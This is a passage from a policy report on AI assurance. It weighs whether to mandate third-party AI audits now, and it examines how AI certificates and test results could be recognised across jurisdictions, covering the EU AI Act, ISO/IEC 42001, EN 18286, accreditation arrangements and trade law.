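The software industry made the fullest argument against legislating now. In a letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) said that audit methods were still developing and varied with the system, the risk and the purpose. A state that designates auditors too early may favour whichever methods already exist. The alliance also complained that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors, although a state designation would make them look credible to customers and courts. It wanted legislators to decide first which uses of AI need outside verification, and to rely on risk management and impact assessments in the meantime.

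The alliance prefers assessments that companies carry out themselves, which is unsurprising because its members would bear much of the cost of compulsory audits. But its members do not all agree. OpenAI is on its membership list, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI publicly supported both California bills.

Parties with less at stake accept the premise about methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The UK government gave much the same reason for not certifying processes.

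New York City's hiring law is the best evidence that an early rule can preserve a poor method. More than three years after the law took effect, its bias audits still centre on the impact ratio, even though that figure leaves out a lot. This is only one city's law, so other early rules may not have the same effect.

The argument is strongest against laws that prescribe a test. Illinois requires an independent auditor, access and publication, but leaves the methods to professional practice, so they can improve without a new statute. However, a company can then set itself easy criteria, and a legislature that avoids writing a bad test into law may end up requiring hardly any test.

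### The case for obligation

Supporters of compulsory assurance reply that companies will not buy enough of it voluntarily. DSIT estimated that customers in the UK might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on assurance than assurers were earning. Most customers wanted assurance to protect their reputations, which gives a company little reason to look for harms that outsiders would not notice.

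The gap is weaker evidence for a duty to buy assurance than it first appears, because it is an estimate of possible spending and the top of the range is nearly five times the bottom. DSIT blamed low demand largely on poor understanding of AI's risks and of assurance, which better guidance might improve. The UK market had also reached £1 billion without a general duty to buy assurance. techUK, which represents companies that sell assurance, says that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for it, but gives no figures.

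DSIT also reports, from a study by a group of UK regulators, that British customers looking for assurance were increasingly guided by foreign laws, notably the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law. Since the UK's own guidance is voluntary, legal duties probably do create demand for assurance. The finding doesn't show how large the effect is, because it covers what guided customers and not how much they spent.

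A legal requirement does not guarantee compliance either, as New York's experience suggests. A law creates demand for assurance only among companies that think it applies to them and expect someone to check whether they comply.

The Business Software Alliance's letter does not address how waiting slows the development of assurance methods. Assurers improve their methods partly by using them on real systems, which they can do only when a company hires them or a government pays, as the Singapore pilot illustrates. If governments wait for mature methods and companies wait for governments, the methods will mature slowly, though an £11 million fund helps a little.

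The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The immaturity of the methods is a good reason not to write a particular test or pass mark into law, but a much weaker reason to let a developer refuse access, choose an auditor in which it owns shares, or keep a bad report secret. The rules against those things come from financial auditing and don't depend on knowing the best way to test a model. Requiring assurance also makes most sense where the people at risk are not the customers. A hospital can refuse to buy untested X-ray software, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that a frontier model carried out had no contract with the developer that they could have refused.

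Governments that are unsure what to require can start with their own purchases. If a health service demands a local test that turns out to be bad, it can change the requirement in its next tender within months, whereas New York has kept its impact ratio for years. But a buyer's conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to it, and a frontier developer with plenty of other customers may decide it doesn't need the contract.

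## Getting assurance recognised in another jurisdiction

Recognition means that an authority in one jurisdiction accepts assurance from another instead of repeating it. An audit accepted in Illinois has no automatic standing in Germany, and a regulator in India may ignore a British certifier's certificate, so a vendor that sells in several countries may pay for much the same work several times. Recognition saves money and can bring useful software to patients sooner, but the authority has to rely on people it did not choose and cannot easily inspect.

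### Test data, certificates and decisions

Suppose an English laboratory has tested version 4.0 of the X-ray software, and the vendor now wants to sell it abroad. A foreign regulator could accept three different things:

| What the regulator accepts | Example | What it takes on trust | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | The software marked 88 of 100 cancers | The laboratory ran the test as described | Whether 88 is good enough, and whether the result applies locally |
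| A certificate | A certifier concluded that the software met a standard | The certifier also judged the evidence correctly | Whether meeting that standard is enough to allow the sale |
| A decision | The British regulator allowed the software on the market | The British regulator also weighed the risks acceptably | Little or nothing |

Regulators give up the least control when they accept only test data from another jurisdiction. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Each country still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. Regulators accept each other's decisions much less often, and usually only where they share the same law. Within the EU, a product that lawfully carries the CE mark can generally be sold in every member state, because all of them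 apply the same rules.

A vendor that advertises "assurance recognised in 20 countries" should say which of the three kinds of recognition it means, because the claim would be true even if regulators in those countries had only agreed to read the test report.

### The argument for recognition

A regulator has good reason to accept a foreign certificate if five things are true:

1. The foreign criteria are equivalent to its own.
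2. The assessor is competent to apply them.
3. Somebody reliable vouches for the assessor.
4. People will use the system in much the same way and the same conditions as in the assessment.
5. The law permits the regulator to accept the certificate.

AI makes most of these harder to satisfy. Two countries can use the same word for different criteria. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for Partnership on AI, Dias gives the example of a well-known set of questions for testing bias in language models, which covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not caste. A recruitment model could do well on all of these and still favour high-caste applicants in India, where the constitution forbids caste discrimination. An American certificate of "fairness" would not help an Indian regulator detect this.

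An assurance team's competence may also not carry over to another jurisdiction. A team that is expert at testing English chatbots may not notice that a reply in Tamil is wrong or insulting. Having another language model mark the replies may not solve this, because that model may be weak in Tamil too.

Accreditation is the usual way to vouch for an assessor, but parts of the AI assurance market lack it. AIUC itself approves the auditors for AIUC-1, so a foreign regulator who wanted an outside opinion of the auditors' work would have no accreditation body to ask.

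Differences in use are probably the most common problem. Fewer than 20% of the world's people speak English, according to Dias, yet assessors mostly develop and carry out their tests in it. Suppose a test in English correctly shows that the airline's refund model gives wrong answers to 0.4% of questions, but the untested error rate in Hindi is 3%. If half the customers on a new route write in Hindi and the rest in English, the overall error rate is 1.7%, well above the 1% that the airline promised.

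Differences between patients can also matter, even for the X-ray software, which has no language problem. Suppose that in England it flags 90% of X-rays from patients with cancer and 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 patients, 60 of them with cancer, it would move 1,048 to the front of the queue. In a region with a lot of tuberculosis, which also leaves marks on the lungs, it might flag 25% of the patients without cancer, which would put 2,539 people at the front. The detection rate on the certificate would still be correct, but the patients with cancer would wait behind more than twice as many others.

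The law can also block recognition when an assessment body is as competent as before. When the UK left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, British assessment bodies lost their status as EU notified bodies. BSI, which assesses medical devices, kept its European work by doing it through a subsidiary in the Netherlands.

### Trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, is meant to stop countries from using product rules to protect their own industries in disguise. It requires members to accept the results of one another's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ, provided the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A regulator with real doubts about a foreign test of an AI system can therefore refuse to accept the results.

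The agreement also covers only goods. It clearly applies to an X-ray machine with AI inside, but trade lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied online, which may count as a service. The WTO's rules on services allow countries to recognise foreign assessments but don't press them to. For much of the AI market, then, trade law provides an argument for recognition but little means of enforcing it.

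### How accreditation bodies recognise one another

Accreditation bodies have their own arrangement, although until the end of 2025 they had two. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one for laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the other for certifiers. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) announced that a single organisation, Global ACI, had replaced ILAC and IAF on 1 January 2026.

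The arrangement works by peer evaluation. Evaluators from other accreditation bodies check whether an accreditation body such as UKAS follows ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. Regional groups organise much of this work. A body that passes can sign the arrangement, and the other signatories then treat the certifiers it accredits as equal in reliability to those they accredit themselves.

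The arrangement does not guarantee acceptance everywhere, because its signatories are accreditation bodies and not governments. A regulator can ignore it unless the regulator's own rules refer to it. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators from Australia's accreditation body, therefore offers wording that they can copy into laws and contracts. The wording requires accreditation from a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". References to the two old arrangements can stay in force while regulators update them.

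Recognition of an AI certificate depends on which standards the arrangement covers. IAF's *Scopes*, an archived list, describes certificates as "equally reliable" when the certifiers follow the same rules and "equivalent" when the certified organisations also meet the same standard. The list includes the standards for information security and medical device quality but not ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. However, the Asia-Pacific regional group APAC (2026) counted AI management systems among its recognised scopes by September 2025. Global ACI can add to the scopes it inherited, so a buyer who wants to rely on a foreign 42001 certificate should check which scopes are currently recognised for the accreditation body behind it.

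Peer evaluation also depends on evaluators who understand the work. APAC had 222 evaluators and technical experts for fields ranging from medical laboratories to anti-bribery systems, but it doesn't report how many of them have any knowledge of machine learning.

Certifiers act as if one accreditation is not always enough. BSI advertised being the first to hold American, British and Dutch accreditations for 42001. It may have wanted all three partly for publicity, but if customers everywhere accepted any one of them, BSI would have had little reason to pay for the other two.

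### Agreements between governments

A mutual recognition agreement is a treaty, so it binds regulators, unlike the accreditation bodies' arrangement. It usually covers a list of product types. Under the most common kind, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the certificate. Nobody has to decide whether the two countries' criteria are equivalent, because the laboratory uses the importing country's. The vendor avoids having the product tested again abroad but still has to meet both countries' requirements.

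These agreements have to be updated when the rules they cover change. The EU and Switzerland had one for medical devices, but a wider political dispute kept them from updating it before new EU device rules took effect in May 2021, and the EU stopped accepting certificates from Swiss bodies. AI rules are changing faster than medical device rules did, so an agreement on AI could also go out of date.

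### Foreign assessment bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act allows for such agreements. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 39*, which includes this year's amendments to the Act, a body established outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with the body's country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

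The European Commission's *Recital 127* cites the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement and says that the Commission should actively explore international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements. A recital explains a law but creates no duties of its own, so nobody could use this one to make the Commission finish a negotiation.

No mutual recognition agreement appears to cover the AI Act yet. The EU has such agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, among others, but they deal with product types such as machinery and telecoms equipment. An American laboratory therefore can't act as a notified body under the Act, however good its AI testing is.

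The EU can still accept foreign test data without accepting a foreign certificate. A notified body may subcontract particular tasks if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for them. A German notified body could therefore have an American laboratory run the tests, as long as the laboratory meets the Act's requirements, and then draw its own conclusion.

An American company, like a European one, can sign its own declaration that its recruitment software complies with the Act, and the EU will accept it. But if the software needed a notified body, the rule would stop the EU from accepting a certificate from an independent American one. This difference is partly justified, because a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so the authorities have someone to pursue. Even so, the shortage of agreements affects the systems that most need outside assessment.

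### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Suppose the X-ray vendor already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, and a German authority accepts that the certifier was competent and the audit sound. The vendor still gains no presumption that it complies with the AI Act, because the audit assessed its management system against ISO/IEC 42001, not against the Act's requirements.

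European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 (Standards.ie, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026), but this did not make it a harmonised standard. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that 42001 was not fully aligned with the AI Act. The Europeans wrote prEN 18286 instead.

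CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have under Article 17 of the EU AI Act. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it became the first harmonised standard to support the Act when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026.

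Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a presentation by three BSI staff, compared the two standards shortly before EN 18286 came out. They found six things that Article 17 requires and 42001 covers partly or not at all:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the process, with a choice of controls |
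| Procedures for managing data | Controls that the organisation may select |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents to the authorities | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation governs its AI work responsibly, while an auditor using EN 18286 checks whether the provider's quality management system keeps each product on a defined list compliant with the EU AI Act for as long as the product exists. "Quality" in EN 18286 means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In the general ISO vocabulary, it means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, which may not cover the people the product affects.

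A 42001 certificate is still useful preparation. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, documents and internal review, so the vendor could keep its policies and meetings and add the missing work on each product. They have a commercial interest in this advice, since BSI sells services around both standards. They also wrongly state that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. But the gaps in the table follow from the text of the Act, and these gaps also help the EU's position in trade law. The WTO agreement requires members to base their rules on international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, and a standard with no procedure for reporting serious incidents is a poor fit for a law that requires one.

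EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, and the European standards on risk management, data, accuracy and cyber security were still drafts in July. CEN-CENELEC therefore exaggerates when it says that EN 18286 "changes everything". A provider of face recognition also cannot use EN 18286 to avoid a notified body, because that exemption depends on harmonised standards for the AI system itself.

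A European certificate may be equally hard to use in other jurisdictions. Naderi and colleagues examined how much of EN 18286 would make sense for a provider whose AI is not high-risk. An auditor could assess about 47% of the standard as written and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% has no content without the Act's duties. A company in Brazil that sells nothing in Europe could improve its work by following much of the standard. But if "quality" means compliance with a law that does not apply to the company, a Brazilian buyer would learn very little from a certificate of quality.

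### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. In October 2023, the US standards institute NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has done the work for one framework can look up which parts of the other it has probably covered.

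A crosswalk helps a company plan. If the second framework has 50 requirements and the crosswalk matches 30 of them, the company can reuse its documents for those 30 and start on the other 20. CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for AI expertise, recommends in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that standards bodies produce more crosswalks, and faster.

But matching topics is easier than matching evidence. NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but lets them choose the measure. Singapore's AI Verify software calculates particular measures. A crosswalk can put the two in the same row because both concern fairness, yet an American company could satisfy NIST's item without calculating the figures that AI Verify produces.

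Crosswalks also can't be safely chained. One framework might require a test for bias by sex, a second a test for "bias", and a third a test for bias by caste. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but a company that has tested only for bias by sex has done none of the testing the third requires.

A larger limit is that a crosswalk covers only criteria. It doesn't show whether an assessor was competent or whether anyone checked, and it doesn't oblige a regulator to accept anything. The NIST and Singapore frameworks have no pass mark, so there is no certificate to accept.

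### What Common Criteria recognises

Governments have gone further with the security of computer products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from the late 1990s and has about 30 members, a laboratory evaluates a product such as a firewall. A national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept.

Each certificate can state an evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the evaluation was more thorough, not that the product is more secure. At level 2, evaluators test the product and study its basic design, and at level 4 they also examine source code.

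Members have to recognise certificates only up to a general limit, which a 2014 revision lowered from level 4 to level 2. A vendor can still have its firewall evaluated at level 4, but other members need only treat the certificate as a level 2 one. They recognise higher levels, up to level 4, only where an international group of experts has written a shared set of requirements for that type of product, called a collaborative protection profile. Members can also refuse to rely on a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

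The limit makes sense even though a deeper evaluation should deserve more trust, because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluators' judgement. Two laboratories are therefore less likely to reach the same result, and a foreign government finds it harder to tell whether the work was good. The exception for shared profiles suggests agreeing in detail how to test one kind of product before recognising more demanding assessments of it.

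An AI arrangement would probably have to start even lower. There is no agreed performance standard for chest X-ray software, so nobody could write a profile for it yet. Unlike a firewall, a language model may also perform differently in Delhi than in London. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier companies require access to the company's most sensitive secrets, and two governments that suspect each other would be least willing to accept each other's word about those audits.

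### Countries with few assessors of their own

Some members of Common Criteria issue certificates and the rest only accept them. This might help poorer countries, because they can use the results without paying for laboratories and a certification authority.

Dias reviewed published evidence and interviewed 20 people who work on AI assurance in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia. Many of the interviewees named a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI chip clusters, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. Renting the most powerful chips from Google can cost $64,000 a month. One widely used academic evaluation of 30 models cost $38,001 in access fees for the closed models and took about 19,500 hours of chip time for the open ones.

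Public money is also scarce. India and Brazil initially allocated roughly $2 million and $7 million to AI trust and safety, compared with $65 million for the UK's AI safety institute and $82 million for the American one in 2025. The access fees for that one academic evaluation would use about 2% of India's allocation. Certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and funds to add AI to their work, one interviewee said, and trained people often emigrate for better pay.

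Accepting foreign assurance works worst where these countries need it most. A foreign certificate would not have saved local evaluators the work of adapting the bias questions for India, which took far more than translation. Before they could test a model, they had to check the existing questions by hand, drop or rewrite those that did not fit, have people confirm that the rest were relevant, translate them into seven Indian languages, check the machine translations and devise new ways of scoring.

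A sensible compromise is to accept the findings in a foreign report that apply in any country and test the rest locally. Whether a vendor protects its model's weights or retests its updates does not depend on the buyer's language. Dias lists assuring organisations, rather than systems, among the easier gains for developing countries. An Indian regulator could accept a foreign audit of the vendor's management and spend its own small budget on testing how the system handles Hindi, Tamil and caste.

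Data laws can complicate even local testing. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to assess AI safety using blockchain cryptography and data that never left people's own devices. Both methods are difficult and expensive. Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected privacy equally well at a fraction of the cost, but Kenyan law and other countries' rules on storing data domestically prevented this.

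Recognition in the other direction is harder. An interviewee told Dias that the companies in developing countries that pay for assurance are mainly those with international clients, because laws such as the EU AI Act require it. If such a company needs a notified body, it will hire a European one, because an assessor in Nairobi can't do the job without an agreement between Kenya and the EU. Local assessors would then lose the customers most likely to pay them, and wouldn't gain the experience they would need to qualify under a future agreement.

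These countries also have little influence over the criteria. Dias cites a 2024 UN survey of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the OECD's. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none. A country that accepts certificates based on standards it didn't help write also accepts other people's view of which harms matter.

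### Does recognition spread the weakest assessor's standard?

CEIMIA attributes the risk of "regulatory venue shopping" to fragmented rules and recommends mutual recognition agreements, so that countries accept one another's audit results. But recognition can make venue shopping more rewarding, because a vendor with a bad product could get a certificate from the most lenient assessor and use it in every participating country, not just the one that issued it.

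In the earlier example of 100 products, 30 of them bad, the careful assurer approved one in ten of the bad products, so 96% of approved products were good. Suppose the careful assurer's country starts to accept certificates from a lenient assurer that approves eight in ten of the bad products. If a third of the vendors with bad products switch to the lenient assurer, the share of approved products that are good falls to about 88%. If all of them switch, it falls to 74%, and the careful assurer's checks no longer keep any bad products out.

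A case from medical devices shows how recognition can spread the consequences of one failed assessment well beyond the country where it happened. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from a German notified body, and other EU countries accepted the implants because of that certificate. The case doesn't prove that recognition lowers standards, because PIP deceived its assessor and might have deceived a French one too.

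Defenders of recognition can point out that refusing it doesn't guarantee a high standard either. A country with lenient assessors, or none, would gain by accepting certificates from a country with careful ones. The objection to recognition is therefore strongest for countries with good assessors, and for agreements that require every member to accept every other member's work. A country can also choose which countries' certificates to accept, without asking for anything in return.

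Peer evaluation is supposed to catch lenient accreditation bodies, and through them lenient certifiers. It is probably better at catching visible failures, such as unqualified auditors, than a habit of giving clients the benefit of the doubt. A recognition agreement could add joint inspections, let any member suspend recognition while it investigates, and have a second country repeat a sample of assessments. Repeat assessments would be the most revealing for AI, because the second country's assessors could rerun the same tests on the same version of the software and compare their conclusions with the original ones.

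A regulator that still has doubts can accept the test data without accepting the certificate. If a lenient assessor passed software that found only 70 of 100 cancers, the regulator would see that result and could refuse to approve the software. It would also have to check how the X-rays were chosen, because an assessor who wanted to please the vendor could have picked only large, easily detected tumours.
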